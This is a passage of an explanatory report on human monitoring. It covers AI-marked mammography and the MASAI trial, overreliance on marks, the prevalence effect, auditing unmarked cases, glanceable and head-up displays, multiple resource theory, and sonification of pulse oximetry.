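| Medium | 50 | 50 | 225 | 18% |
| Strict | 16 | 84 | 13 | 55% |

Only a better model can reduce both kinds of error at once, but the improvement may be limited to faults that people already find. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms* compared two versions of a model that scores breast X-rays from 1 to 10. The newer version gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, which are found between screenings, the share stayed at about 45%. Some of those cancers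 were probably invisible at screening, so no model could have marked them all. But a tester who counted only the cancers found at screening would not have known that the newer version did no better on the ones radiologists had missed.

### Correct and incorrect marks

A mark saves time by telling a person where to look first. Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2023), in *Fast, Accurate, But Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*, use a simple model in which a person checks objects one by one and on average finds the target halfway through:

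search time = a + nT ÷ 2

Here n is the number of objects, T is the time needed to check one, and a is the time needed to confirm the target and respond. A perfect mark reduces this to a + T. In an earlier experiment by the same laboratory, a perfect mark cut the time people took to find an object in a room from 10 seconds to 5. The researchers estimated a at 4.6 seconds and T at 0.29 seconds.

The model may also explain why an occasional wrong mark adds little time. If the mark is right 83% of the time, and people search the other objects whenever it is wrong, the average search takes about 5.8 seconds. That is still much less than 10 seconds, but the estimate assumes that people notice when the mark is wrong.

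Early experiments with small displays were less encouraging. *Highlighting Validity and Placement of Risk Information in Drug Manufacturers' Direct-to-Consumer Web Pages* (Hicks, 2007) describes a 1985 study by Gomberg in which people looked for one digit among five. Marking one of the digits slowed the search, whether the mark was a box, blinking or reversed colours. In 1989, Fisher and Tan investigated this paradox by studying highlighting validity, which is how often the marked item is the one the person wants. When the marks were right half the time, people searched faster with colour than with blinking or reversed digits, but no faster than with no marks. After a second experiment with marks that were always right, Fisher and Tan concluded that performance depended heavily on how valid people expected the marks to be.

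This is less surprising given how little time the marks can save. A person who checks five digits in random order needs three looks on average. If she always starts with the marked digit and the mark is right half the time, she needs 2.25. At 0.29 seconds a look, she saves about a fifth of a second, which she could easily lose if blinking makes the digit harder to read. She saves even less if she doesn't trust the marks enough to start with them.

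Marks help more on crowded screens. Rudisill, O'Brien and colleagues (1991), in *Display Format and Highlighting Validity Effects on Search Performance Using Complex Visual Displays*, tested them on realistic Space Shuttle displays. On the existing screens, which were badly laid out, correct marks made searches faster and incorrect ones did no measurable harm. On redesigned screens, marks made no reliable difference, so a better layout may remove much of the need for them. Hicks found a similar pattern on web pages about drug risks, where correct marks improved speed and accuracy and incorrect ones did no significant harm.

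These experiments mostly gave people one known target to look for. Someone monitoring a system often doesn't know what kind of fault to expect or how many there are, and may stop looking after finding one.

### A marked target and a more important one

Yeh and Wickens (2001), in *Display signaling in augmented reality*, had sixteen military personnel fly an unmanned aircraft and search the terrain for camouflaged targets, some of which the display marked. The marks helped people detect expected targets but drew their attention away from unexpected ones. When the marks were right only 75% of the time, they distracted people less but also helped them less, so making marks less reliable doesn't solve the problem.

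The unmarked target that people miss can be more important than the marked one. Warden and colleagues describe research by Yeh and colleagues in which soldiers received cues on a hand-held screen or as an arrow in a head-mounted display. The cues were right 85% of the time. The arrow helped more when it was right and did more harm when it pointed at the wrong object. Head-mounted cues also reduced the detection of unmarked high-priority threats.

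Warden and colleagues had 56 people look for an object among 48 in a room. Some searched unaided, while others had an arrow pointing to the object, a small map showing its position, or a picture of it that stayed in view. For one group, the cue was wrong in 17% of trials. The arrow and the map helped more than the picture overall, but people were more likely to follow the most effective cue without checking it. In the laboratory's earlier test, with cues that were always right, the arrow saved 5 seconds and the picture 1, but both improved accuracy equally. A designer could combine a mark that shows where to look with a reference image that makes a wrong mark easier to recognize.

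### When faults are rare

People miss more targets when targets are rare, even without any marks. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, had people look for tools among other objects. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when one image in ten did, and 30% when one in 100 did. When tools were rare, people gave up sooner on images that seemed to have none.

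Some of these misses may have been hasty keypresses. When Fleck and Mitroff (2007) repeated a similar search but let people correct their last answer, the effect largely disappeared. Wolfe and colleagues also let people correct their answers, in a harder search of simulated baggage X-rays, and the effect remained. They found that when targets were rare, people mainly adopted a stricter criterion for reporting one, so misses rose while false alarms fell. Short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, made people more willing to report targets again.

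The effect also occurs in hospitals. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with known cancers and 50 normal ones to a hospital's regular screening work over nine months. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When radiologists read the same cases in a separate test session, where half of the women had cancer, they missed 12%. A laboratory test with frequent faults can therefore overstate how many faults a person would catch at work.

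Marks can make this worse for unmarked faults. With the loose threshold in the earlier table, 5% of marked records contain a fault but only 0.2% of unmarked ones do, compared with 1% of all records. A reader who learns this has good reason to hurry through the unmarked records, which makes her even less likely to notice the 16 faults there.

### Early computer-aided mammography

In 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration approved the first commercial system for computer-aided detection in mammograms. Radiologists were supposed to read each image unaided, then display the computer's marks and recheck those places. There were many marks to check. If a system puts two false marks on each examination and five women in 1,000 have cancer, radiologists have to dismiss about 400 false marks for every woman with cancer.

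Fenton and colleagues (2007) studied about 429,000 mammograms from 43 US facilities, seven of which had introduced software that marks suspicious areas. At those seven, the share of women without cancer whom radiologists correctly cleared fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, and biopsies rose by about 20%. The share of cancers they caught rose from 80.4% to 84%, but that change could be due to chance. On these figures, the marks mostly made radiologists more likely to call women back.

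Lehman and colleagues (2015) examined about 626,000 digital mammograms from 2003 to 2009. Radiologists caught 85.3% of cancers with the marks and 87.3% without them, with nearly the same false alarm rates. The 107 radiologists who worked both ways caught 83.3% with the marks and 89.6% without. Radiologists were not randomly assigned to use the marks, so the women screened with and without them may have differed. Still, a large benefit should have shown up in studies of this size.

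Alberdi and colleagues (2004) found a possible reason in a British experiment. They chose cases that included many cancers the computer had failed to mark. Readers who saw the computer's output caught 21% of the unmarked cancers, while readers who saw the same images without it caught 46%. Those with the output may have taken the absence of a mark as a sign that nothing was there.

### The Swedish trial

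Newer AI systems can also be used to decide how many people should look at an image. European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram, so sending most images to only one saves far more time than marking suspicious spots. Marking helps the radiologist but doesn't necessarily make reading faster. In a reader study cited by *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, AI support raised the hit rate from 83% to 86% and lowered the false alarm rate from 23% to 21%. Reading time was about the same, at 146 seconds without AI and 149 with it.

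*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports on the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial, which randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to standard reading by two radiologists. In the AI-supported group, the AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations with scores up to 9, and two read those with a score of 10, which made up 7.2% of the group.

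For scores of 8 and above, the AI also marked suspicious areas. Radiologists could see the risk score from the start, but they could see the marks only by turning them on at the end of their reading. The researchers showed the score so that radiologists would know how common cancer was among the images in front of them, and would therefore raise fewer false alarms at low scores and miss fewer cancers at high ones. This uses the prevalence effect, but it may also lead radiologists to miss more cancers at low scores.

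Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. The table combines data from the two publications with the interval cancer counts from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

| | AI-supported | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
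| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Hit rate | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False alarm rate | 1.5% | 1.5% |

Radiologists needed 181 readings for each cancer they found with AI support, compared with 419 without it. Their d′ rose from about 2.8 to 3.0, so they did not find more cancers just by recalling more women. The trial counted readings, not minutes, so the 44% reduction in workload saved 44% of the time only if the remaining readings took no longer than before.

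The evidence on interval cancers is weaker. Lund University reports a 12% drop, but this could easily be due to chance, since Gommers and colleagues give a ratio of 0.88 with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The trial was designed to show, and did show, that AI-supported screening was no more than 20% worse by this measure.

The hit rate is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, or 338 ÷ 420 with AI support. Radiologists with AI support found 76 more cancers at screening than those without it, but their group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably have come to light after the follow-up ended, or never. Earlier treatment could help women whose cancers would have appeared later, but women whose cancers would never have appeared would have had treatment they didn't need. Hernström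 and colleagues report that the extra cancers were mostly small invasive ones that had not spread to the lymph nodes, and that the AI group had no increase in the least aggressive kind of early growth. They regard this as a sign of useful early detection, which longer follow-up would have to confirm.

Against the overall trend, radiologists found fewer invasive lobular cancers with AI support (31) than without it (40). These tumours can be hard to see on a mammogram. Hernström and colleagues considered whether the AI tends to give them low scores, but an earlier study did not support this. The difference may be due to chance, but a model that is better on average could still be worse for one kind of fault.

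The trial tested the marks as part of a package, so it cannot show how much they contributed. Other studies separate the parts somewhat better. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, describes a Korean study in which AI supported a single radiologist. Detection rose from 5.01 to 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women, with no significant change in recalls. In ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, one radiologist with AI as the second reader found about 4% more cancers than two radiologists did. The review advises against pooling these results with MASAI because the three studies were designed to answer different questions.

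### Accepting a wrong mark

People can rely too much on marks by accepting a false one or by taking the absence of a mark as evidence that nothing is wrong. Radiologists in the MASAI trial seem to have resisted false marks well. Hernström and colleagues instructed them to recall women in the highest-risk group, about 1% of examinations, unless the finding was obviously a false alarm, but the radiologists recalled only 38.9% of these women. This doesn't show how carefully they read the images with low scores, where relying too much on the AI could make them miss a cancer.

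Wrong suggestions can mislead even experienced radiologists. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced group chose the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but 20% of the time when it was wrong. The most experienced group was misled less often, but its accuracy still fell from 82% to 46%.

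One remedy is to make people judge first and show them the marks afterwards. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this and two other ways of making people think before they accept an AI's advice about meals. Together, these methods reduced overreliance compared with showing the advice and an explanation, but people liked them less. Fogliato and colleagues (2022) tested judging first with 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who recorded a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether the AI was right or wrong. Judging first may therefore make people stick to their own mistakes as well as reject the AI's.

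The early mammography systems already showed marks only after the radiologist had read the images without them, and the large US studies found little benefit. A radiologist who knows that marks will follow may read less carefully the first time. Designers can preserve the first judgment by recording it before the marks appear and letting the marks add cases for review but not remove any.

Similarly, software in a German screening programme warned radiologists when they cleared an image it had rated highly suspicious, and these warnings led to 204 cancer diagnoses. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that, among 463,094 women, screening found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without, at a similar recall rate. The study was not randomized, so differences between the groups could explain some of the gap.

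In ScreenTrustCAD, radiologists read the images without seeing the AI's results, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. If the AI's score exceeded a threshold, the case went to a meeting for a joint decision even if no radiologist had flagged it. This design prevents marks from influencing the first reading, but someone still has to read every image in full, so it saves less time than telling people where to look.

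### When marking pays off

Marking raises the overall hit rate when people gain more on marked faults than they lose on unmarked ones. If m is the share of faults that the model marks, then

overall hit rate = m × hit rate on marked faults + (1 − m) × hit rate on unmarked faults

Suppose the reviewer from the earlier example catches 60% of faults unaided. With marks, she catches 75% of the marked faults but only 40% of the unmarked ones. If the model marks 80% of faults, her overall hit rate rises to 68%. If it marks half of them, her hit rate falls to 57.5%. Her hit rate stays at 60% if the model marks about 57% of faults.

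How many faults she finds per hour also depends on her speed. With marks on 80% of faults, she might go from 15 records an hour to 20 because she spends less time on unmarked records. If her hit rate stayed at 68%, she would find about 50% more faults per hour. But going faster through unmarked records would also make her more likely to miss the faults in them, so a tester has to measure speed and both hit rates together.

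### Auditing the unmarked cases

To learn what the marks leave out, an auditor can take a random sample of unmarked records and read them in full without seeing the scores. The estimate is then

missed faults ≈ (faults found ÷ auditor's hit rate) × (unmarked records ÷ records sampled)

At the medium threshold in the earlier table, the model marks 275 records and leaves 9,725 unmarked. The auditor reads 1,000 of the unmarked ones and finds three faults. If her hit rate is 60%, she should estimate that the model missed about 49 faults, close to the true number of 50. The model marked 50 faults, so she would correctly conclude that it catches about half.

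She would need some luck to get that close. If she found three faults, the total missed could be anywhere from about 10 to 140. If she found none, it could still be nearly 50. The audit would also take 67 hours at four minutes a record.

An auditor can make better use of her time by sampling more heavily just below the threshold, where most missed faults are likely to be, and weighting the results to correct for the uneven sampling. She should still sample some records with very low scores, because a model may give a very low score to an unfamiliar kind of fault.

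Airports test screeners with software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage and records whether the screener reports them. This measures the screener's hit rate and makes targets less rare, which should counteract the prevalence effect. But it only tests for threats that somebody thought to include.

None of these checks shows whether the marks themselves made people overlook faults. To test this, a tester can hide the marks on a random half of the records and compare people's hit rates in each half on faults the model missed. A lower hit rate with the marks visible would be the loss that Alberdi and colleagues found. The test needs enough of these faults, so the tester may have to plant some.

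Many cancers missed in breast screening are eventually discovered because they cause symptoms. In MASAI, this follow-up took two years, and the researchers could not tell from the number of interval cancers alone whether the AI had failed to mark a visible tumour, the radiologist had dismissed it, or there had been nothing to see. Finding out requires re-examining the original images.

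## How much can be read at a glance during another task?

The radiologists in the Swedish trial could give each image their full attention, but pilots and drivers have to monitor displays while steering and can only look briefly. Designers make glanceable displays for people in this position. In experiments, people could compare two values on a watch-sized chart in under half a second, and pilots kept to their flight path better when the data was overlaid on their view of the runway. But pilots using these overlays also took longer to notice an unexpected obstacle on the runway, and some never saw it.

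### Why some tasks combine better than others

In *Multiple Resources and Mental Workload* (2008), Wickens describes reviewing more than 50 studies of people doing two tasks at once. People combined tasks better when the tasks used different mental structures, and in those cases making one task harder often did not impair the other. In 1973 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman had described attention as a general pool of mental effort that all tasks draw on. With a single pool, a second task would interfere with the first only to the extent that it was demanding, regardless of whether the person read, listened or spoke. Kahneman himself noted some interference that this could not explain.

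His multiple resource theory separates these structures along four dimensions.

| Dimension | Separate resources | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Stage of processing | Perceiving and thinking, or choosing and carrying out an action | Noticing a temperature, or turning a valve |
| Code | Spatial or verbal | The angle of a pointer, or a word |
| Sense | Sight or hearing | A warning light, or a tone |
| Visual channel | Focal or ambient | Reading a label, or sensing that the car is drifting |

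Focal vision, mostly at the centre of gaze, picks out fine detail. Ambient vision covers the whole visual field and registers orientation and movement, so a driver can glance down at the dashboard and still stay in lane.

Wickens wanted each dimension to match both a known division in the brain and a choice that designers face, such as whether to use speech, tones or text. Using separate resources reduces interference between tasks but doesn't eliminate it, because someone who listens to one thing while watching another still has to perceive both. If one is speech and the other is text, both also require language processing.

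### Adding up the interference

Wickens and his colleagues turned the theory into a simple score:

interference = demand of task 1 + demand of task 2 + conflict

Each demand is 0 for an automatic task, 1 for an easy one and 2 for a difficult one. The conflict term is the number of dimensions, from 0 to 4, on which both tasks need the same resource. The total therefore runs from 0 to 8.

Suppose the reactor operator has a difficult task tonight, following a temperature trend on her screen, and an easy one, tracking the pressure in another vessel. She can read the pressure as a number on the screen or hear it over a headset. The values below are illustrative.

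| | Number on screen | Spoken number |
|---|---|---|
| Demand of the temperature task | 2 | 2 |
| Demand of the pressure task | 1 | 1 |
| Both need perception | 1 | 1 |
| Both are spatial, or both verbal | 0 | 0 |
| Both need sight | 1 | 0 |
| Both need focal vision | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 6 | 4 |

The model predicts that the spoken number will interfere less, but not that it will interfere a third less, because the scores only rank the options. The total also doesn't show which task she will do worse, because that depends on which one she prioritizes. If the designer drew the pressure as a bar instead, both tasks would be spatial and the total would rise to 7. A bar that took no effort to read would bring it back to 6.

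Horrey and Wickens tested a slightly modified version of the model in a driving simulator. Drivers on three kinds of road did a second task, with information they heard, saw in front of them or saw lower down in the car. Across these nine conditions, the model accounted for 98% of the variance in how much doing both tasks hurt responses to unexpected hazards, and 92% of the variance in how much it hurt the second task. The model predicted lane keeping poorly, which Wickens attributes to this version leaving out ambient vision and to drivers protecting lane keeping at the expense of everything else. An experimenter who had measured only lane keeping might have concluded that the displays interfered little with driving.

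*Predicting the Unpredictable* (Hooey, Wickens and colleagues, 2009) makes a similar comparison for air traffic control instructions, pooling simulator studies in which some of the instructions contained errors. Pilots missed 69% of the errors when the instruction came only as text, 38% when they also heard it, and 33% when it came only as speech, though the speech-only figure comes from a single study of 18 people. These figures don't measure one advantage of text that Helleberg and Wickens point out. Text can wait until the pilot has finished something urgent, whereas a radio call typically requires an immediate response.

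### Charts on a watch

If the second display has to be visual, the designer can at least make each look short. Field studies of smartwatches found that people took about two seconds to check the time, and that more than half of uses lasted five seconds or less. In *Glanceable Visualization*, Blascheck, Besançon and colleagues (2018) measured how much less time people might need to read a chart.

Participants viewed a watch fixed to a stand at a typical reading distance and angle. Each chart showed 7, 12 or 24 values, and participants had to say which of two values marked with black dots was larger. The chart disappeared after a set time, and four other images followed to remove any afterimage. The next chart appeared for less time after three correct answers and for more time after each mistake. This procedure was meant to find the exposure time at which participants were right about 91%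 of the time.

Eighteen people took part in the first experiment, where the smaller value was always 75% of the larger. Another 18 took part in the second, where the difference varied at random. These are the average exposures from the second experiment, with the share of wrong answers in brackets.

| Chart | 7 values | 12 values | 24 values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donut | 178 ms (13%) | 202 ms (13%) | 267 ms (18%) |
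| Bar | 181 ms (16%) | 232 ms (23%) | 443 ms (29%) |
| Radial bar | 560 ms (28%) | 853 ms (28%) | 3,905 ms (31%) |

A radial bar chart bends each bar into an arc around a common centre, so people have to compare lengths along different circles. It was clearly the slowest chart in this experiment, and the overall difference between bars and donuts could be due to chance. In the first experiment, donuts were faster than bars, but the dots may have helped. They sat in the middle of each donut segment but at the base of each bar, so the eye had to travel up to find the bar's end.

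These times look better than they are, because people could be right by guessing. With two possible answers, guessing gives 50% correct, so someone who is wrong 29% of the time does as well as a person who sees the answer on 42% of trials and guesses on the rest. Many participants also judged from the size of one marked value whether it was likely to be the larger, instead of comparing the two. Participants' confidence did follow their accuracy here. With 24 values, 16 of the 18 participants in the second experiment felt most confident with the donut.

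Participants could compare two marked values in a quarter of a second, but that was not enough time to read all 24. Someone who didn't know which of the 276 possible pairs mattered would have to search. The charts had no labels or axes, the watch did not move, and participants had no other task, so Blascheck and colleagues describe their times as a lower bound. By the sampling arithmetic for a panel of dials, an operator who took shorter looks could monitor more instruments, but only if she could still get the information she needed from looks this short.

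### Three hundred sensors on one chart

A factory engineer has to find the one or two sensors that matter. *Usability Evaluation of an Ecological Interface for Process Control Health Monitoring*, a report by Upton, Doherty and O'Regan from Trinity College Dublin, describes their redesign of a chart for computer chip makers. The chart covered 20 measurements on each of 15 machines, or 300 sensors. The old version plotted every reading by height, with a different icon for each machine, so icons with similar values hid one another. The new version was a grid with machines along one axis and measurements along the other. Each sensor's symbol grew larger and more strongly coloured as its reading moved off target.

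Twenty people who had never seen either chart looked for sensors outside their limits, machines with any such sensors, machines with at least three, and measurements whose limits seemed to be set wrongly. Each chart contained zero to three of the things they were looking for.

When there were one or two bad sensors, people found them and the machines they belonged to faster and with fewer mistakes on the grid than on the other chart. With three, the advantage was less consistent. When every sensor was within its limits, people took about as long with either chart to confirm that none was bad. A well-run factory is usually in this state, so the grid could save little time on most routine checks. It did help people confirm faster that no machine had three or more bad sensors.

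Depending on the task, 14 or 16 of the 20 participants preferred the grid. Four process engineers who knew the old chart also tried both. One said, "I don't like it and I don't think it will work." But on average the four were faster with the grid in every task when there was something to find. Their errors varied too much to compare.

Upton and colleagues let people look for as long as they liked and gave them no other task, so the experiment doesn't show that anyone could read the grid at a glance. It does suggest that a display would be easier to read at a glance if the abnormal sensor were the largest and brightest thing on the screen and its position identified the machine. The grid loses precision, though, because it sorts readings into a few ordered ranges, and a sensor can drift across a whole range before its symbol changes.

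### Changes between glances

Someone who glances at a display may not notice what has changed since the last glance, a failure psychologists call change blindness. A sudden change normally produces a flicker or movement that draws the eye. If the change happens during a blink, an eye movement or a look elsewhere, the person misses that signal and has to compare the new view with her memory of the old one. In a common demonstration, a photograph and an altered copy alternate, separated by a brief blank. People can search for many seconds for a change that would be obvious without the blank.

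The reactor operator faces this problem if her glanceable display shows the temperature as a plain bar. The bar is at 80 °C when she turns to another task and at 83 °C when she looks back six minutes later. It moves too slowly for her to see the change, and it looks normal unless she remembers the earlier height. A faint line marking the level ten minutes ago would let her compare two visible heights instead of relying on memory, and people in the watch experiments made such comparisons quickly. A trend line would also show the change but takes up more space. For a brief event that ends before she looks back, the display needs a mark that stays until she acknowledges it.

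### Data in front of the windscreen

Another way to avoid missing changes is to keep the display in view all the time. A head-up display projects flight data onto a sheet of glass that the pilot looks through, and the image is usually focused far away so that the pilot's eyes need not readjust. The display also reduces eye movements. Long (1994), in *Implications of Object vs. Space Based Theories of Attention*, cites an experiment in which people could use two sources of information without moving their eyes if the sources were within about 6 degrees of each other. Beyond that, they had to move their eyes, which hurt performance by nearly the same amount whatever the distance. Past about 22 degrees, they also had to turn their heads, and performance got steadily worse with distance.

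*Cognitive issues in head-up displays*, by Fischer, Haines and Price (1980), describes eight airline pilots flying approaches in a Boeing 727 simulator in poor visibility, turbulence and wind shear. They followed the flight path better with a head-up display than with conventional instruments in every condition tested. When an obstacle appeared on the runway, they took an average of 4.13 seconds to respond with the head-up display and 1.75 seconds without it, and two of the eight never saw the obstacle with the head-up display. An airliner approaching at 70 metres a second travels about 170 metres in the extra 2.4 seconds.

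These pilots failed to notice something unexpected while attending to something else, which psychologists call inattentional blindness. This was not change blindness, because the obstacle was in plain sight and the pilots didn't have to remember an earlier view. A faint line showing the previous reading would therefore not have helped them.

The comparison was also uneven, since the head-up display differed from the old instruments in format, optical distance and position. Long removed the first two differences in a simulator experiment with 32 pilots by showing the same symbols at the same optical distance, either head-up or 13 degrees lower. In cloud, pilots kept to the flight path better with the symbols head-up. On the last approach, a wide-body airliner taxied onto the runway, and pilots using the head-up position were slower to abandon the landing (F(1, 21) = 4.8, p < 0.04). Long excluded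 seven pilots from this analysis, one who had expected the event and six who said they had deliberately waited to see whether the airliner would take off. This is modest evidence on its own, because there were few observations and some were excluded afterwards, but it agrees with the earlier result. Of the 32 pilots, 27 preferred the head-up position.

A likely explanation is that people can't fully attend to the symbols and the world behind them at once, so they still have to shift attention even when the overlap reduces eye movement. McCann, Foyle and Johnston (1993) tested this idea with a simulated runway approach in *Attentional Limitations with Head-Up Displays*. According to the summary in *Modelling Attentional Effects with Head-Up Displays* (McCann, Lynch and colleagues, 1993), people responded faster when everything they needed was on the display, or everything was in the world,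 than when they had to combine the two.

Fadden, Wickens and Ververs (2000), in *Costs and Benefits of Head up Displays*, combined every study they could find comparing the same information shown head-up and head-down. Head-up displays were better for most tasks, but they made pilots worse at detecting events on the final approach, though only when the events were entirely unexpected. Hooey and colleagues later pooled the miss rates for surprising or very infrequent events.

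| Events missed | With the display | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Head-up display, events outside the window | 36% | 27% |
| Head-up display, events on the instrument panel | 46% | 51% |
| Flight path drawn as a "highway in the sky", events outside | 45% | 22% |

The difference for events on the instrument panel was not statistically significant. For events outside, a head-up display led to about one additional miss in every 11 events. The highway display did more harm, even though it was on the panel, below the windscreen, in all of the studies, so an absorbing picture can hold a pilot's attention wherever it is. These figures combine different pilots, tasks and simulators, many with one pilot where an airliner has two. They also leave out false alarms, so they can't show whether d′ fell or the pilots' criterion became stricter.

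Pilots without a head-up display still missed more than a quarter of the events outside, so the display is only part of the problem. Expectation mattered more, as pilots missed half of the first unexpected events outside the window but 23% of later ones. Hooey and colleagues suggest reminding pilots of places where incursions or birds are common, and having one pilot look outside whenever the other uses the display.

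Designers have also tried symbols that move with the objects they represent, such as an outline that stays over the runway. Fadden and colleagues found that these work better than symbols that don't move this way. In Long's experiment, once pilots were out of the cloud, only these symbols still had an advantage for following the flight path when shown head-up. They didn't clearly remove the delay in noticing the airliner, probably because it was unexpected and had no outline drawn around it.

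The trade-off seems to extend beyond cockpits. Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2023) analysed 17 studies in *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Cost and Benefits of Overlay versus Separate Displays*. People responded faster with overlaid displays, and no less accurately, when they had to combine information from the display and the world. But they were more accurate with separate displays when they had to concentrate on one of the two.

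### Objections to the theory

Multiple resource theory explains why a spoken number may interfere less than a written one, but some limits apply to every pair of tasks. According to the bottleneck theory associated with Harold Pashler, people choose responses largely one at a time. An operator deciding what to do about the pressure may have to delay her decision about the temperature, whether she read the pressure or heard it. Wickens replies that this fits the stage dimension of his theory, with response selection drawing on a very scarce resource. His reply makes the two theories compatible, but it also implies that moving information to another sense helps people take it in more than it helps them act on it.

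Some interference between tasks has little to do with resources. A person who reads one set of digits while remembering another may mix them up, and the simple score doesn't account for this. Other researchers have added resources to improve the model's fit, and David Boles distinguishes 17. But a longer list makes it harder to tie each resource to a part of the brain, and a designer would probably find four questions easier to use than 17.

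The score also can't show whether a design is safe. A total of 4 is better than 6, but both designs may be manageable on a quiet night and too demanding in an emergency. Wickens says the model is mainly for comparing designs, not for predicting a level of performance, and he lists the lack of a common scale for the "red line" of overload as an unsolved problem. The theory matters most once two tasks together exceed a person's capacity. An operator with capacity to spare may do equally well with the written and the spoken number.

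The four dimensions also don't fully explain why the pilots missed the obstacle. A head-up display and a panel below it both need sight and focal vision, so they get the same conflict score. They differ in where they are and what the pilot attends to, and Wickens acknowledges that researchers don't understand well how people choose what to attend to. People become absorbed in one task, or let a sound interrupt a more important one. In *A Computational Multiple Resource Theory Approach to Modeling Dual-Task Interference*, El Iskandarani, Wickens and colleagues (2025) tested 39 people in virtual reality and examined the distance between displays and the priority of each task alongside resource conflict.

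### Questions that a glance can answer

A well-designed glanceable display can show whether something is wrong and where, which of two marked values is larger, and whether a reading has risen if the old level is still visible. The designer must have chosen these questions beforehand, so the display can't be relied on to reveal an event that nobody planned to show. It may also keep the person looking at it while such an event happens elsewhere.

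An operator can rarely tell at a glance why something is wrong. The grid can show that vessel 4 is too hot, but to find the cause she has to remember each reading while she looks at the next, and decide which explanation fits them all. She will probably have to stop her other task to do this, so a glanceable display should make it easy to open the full data at the right place.

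## Can people monitor by ear while doing something else?

An operator can hear a sound while looking at something else, whereas a glanceable display only helps if she looks at it. Anaesthetists already depend on a monitor that beeps with every heartbeat, at a lower pitch when the patient's blood carries less oxygen. Researchers have tried similar sounds for monitoring breathing, factories, computer networks, sleep and heart attacks. In several experiments, sound helped people follow a process with fewer looks or respond sooner to a change. But listeners were poor at judging exact values, and adding sound to a screen did not reliably help them find more faults.

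### From alarms to continuous sound

Sonification presents data as non-speech sound whose pitch, tempo or other qualities change with the values. The table compares it with other sounds the reactor operator might hear.

| Sound | How it works | At the reactor |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | Sounds when a reading meets a condition that needs action | A horn at 83 °C |
| Auditory icon | Imitates an everyday sound that people associate with the event | Dripping water when the cooling flow is low |
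| Earcon | Plays a short musical phrase that people have to learn | Three falling notes when the feed pump stops |
| Continuous sonification | Follows a value all the time | A hum that rises with the temperature |

These types overlap, since an alarm can use an earcon or an auditory icon. But a horn set to sound at 83 °C is silent at 82 °C, whereas a continuous hum would already be higher in pitch than usual. *Sonification and augmented cognition* describes the listener as monitoring a constant sound for small changes. She has to decide for herself whether a change matters, and she has to put up with the sound even on nights when nothing is wrong.

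Designers can make a continuous sonification through audification, which means playing the data itself as a sound wave, usually sped up to make slow changes audible. Bornmann (2024), in *The sound of science*, calls parameter mapping the predominant technique. The designer assigns each value to a quality of the sound, such as pitch, loudness or duration. Pilots tried this in 1945, according to *Using sonification*, and needed only an hour to learn to fly by ear. The sound swept to one side when the aircraft turned and changed pitch when it tilted, and the rate of a "putt putt" sound indicated its speed.

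### Judging oxygen levels from a tone

The pulse oximeter is the best-known example of parameter mapping. It shines light through a fingertip to estimate oxygen saturation, the share of haemoglobin in the blood that carries oxygen. The monitor beeps once per heartbeat, so the tempo follows the heart rate, while the pitch follows the saturation. Suppose a monitor plays 554 Hz at 100% saturation and drops one semitone, the step between neighbouring piano keys, for each percentage point lost:

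pitch in Hz = 554 ÷ 2^((100 − saturation) ÷ 12)

The pulse oximeter beeps at 466 Hz when oxygen saturation is 97% and at 311 Hz when it is 90%. At a heart rate of 80 beats per minute, it beeps every 0.75 seconds.

A healthy listener can detect a change in frequency of about 0.5% between 500 and 4,000 Hz (Riveros Perez, Jimenez and colleagues, 2019, *Are Anesthesiology Providers Good Guessers?*). On the invented monitor, losing the first percentage point of saturation lowers the pitch by 5.6%, so an anaesthetist in a quiet room should easily hear the drop. But few people have absolute pitch, so she can't tell from a single beep that the saturation is 97%. If noise covers the beeps while the pitch is falling, she later hears a steady pitch with nothing to compare it with, and misses the change much as she would if she had looked away while a bar on a screen moved.

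Riveros Perez and colleagues tested how well 60 anaesthesia staff, from interns to senior doctors, could estimate heart rate and oxygen saturation from recordings played in a quiet room. Some recordings came with waveforms on a screen, but none came with the numbers. When the heart rate was steady and the saturation was 100%, the average error was about 6 beats a minute and 2.4 percentage points. When the heart rate rose by five beats every three seconds, the error was about 22 beats, and most guesses were too low. Delay may explain part of this, since a guess based on the tempo 13 seconds earlier would be about 22 beats too low. When heart rate and saturation fell together, the errors were about 9 beats and 3.7 points. Seeing the waveforms made no significant difference.

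An error of 3.7 points could lead a clinician to mistake a low saturation of 94% for a safe one. Paterson, Sanderson and colleagues, in *The effectiveness of pulse oximetry sonification enhanced with tremolo and brightness*, treat 97% to 100% as the target range, 90% to 96% as low and anything below 90% as critical. However, Riveros Perez and colleagues asked people for saturation values and did not measure how soon they noticed a fall. Clinicians can usually hear which way the pitch is moving, and they can then look at the number.

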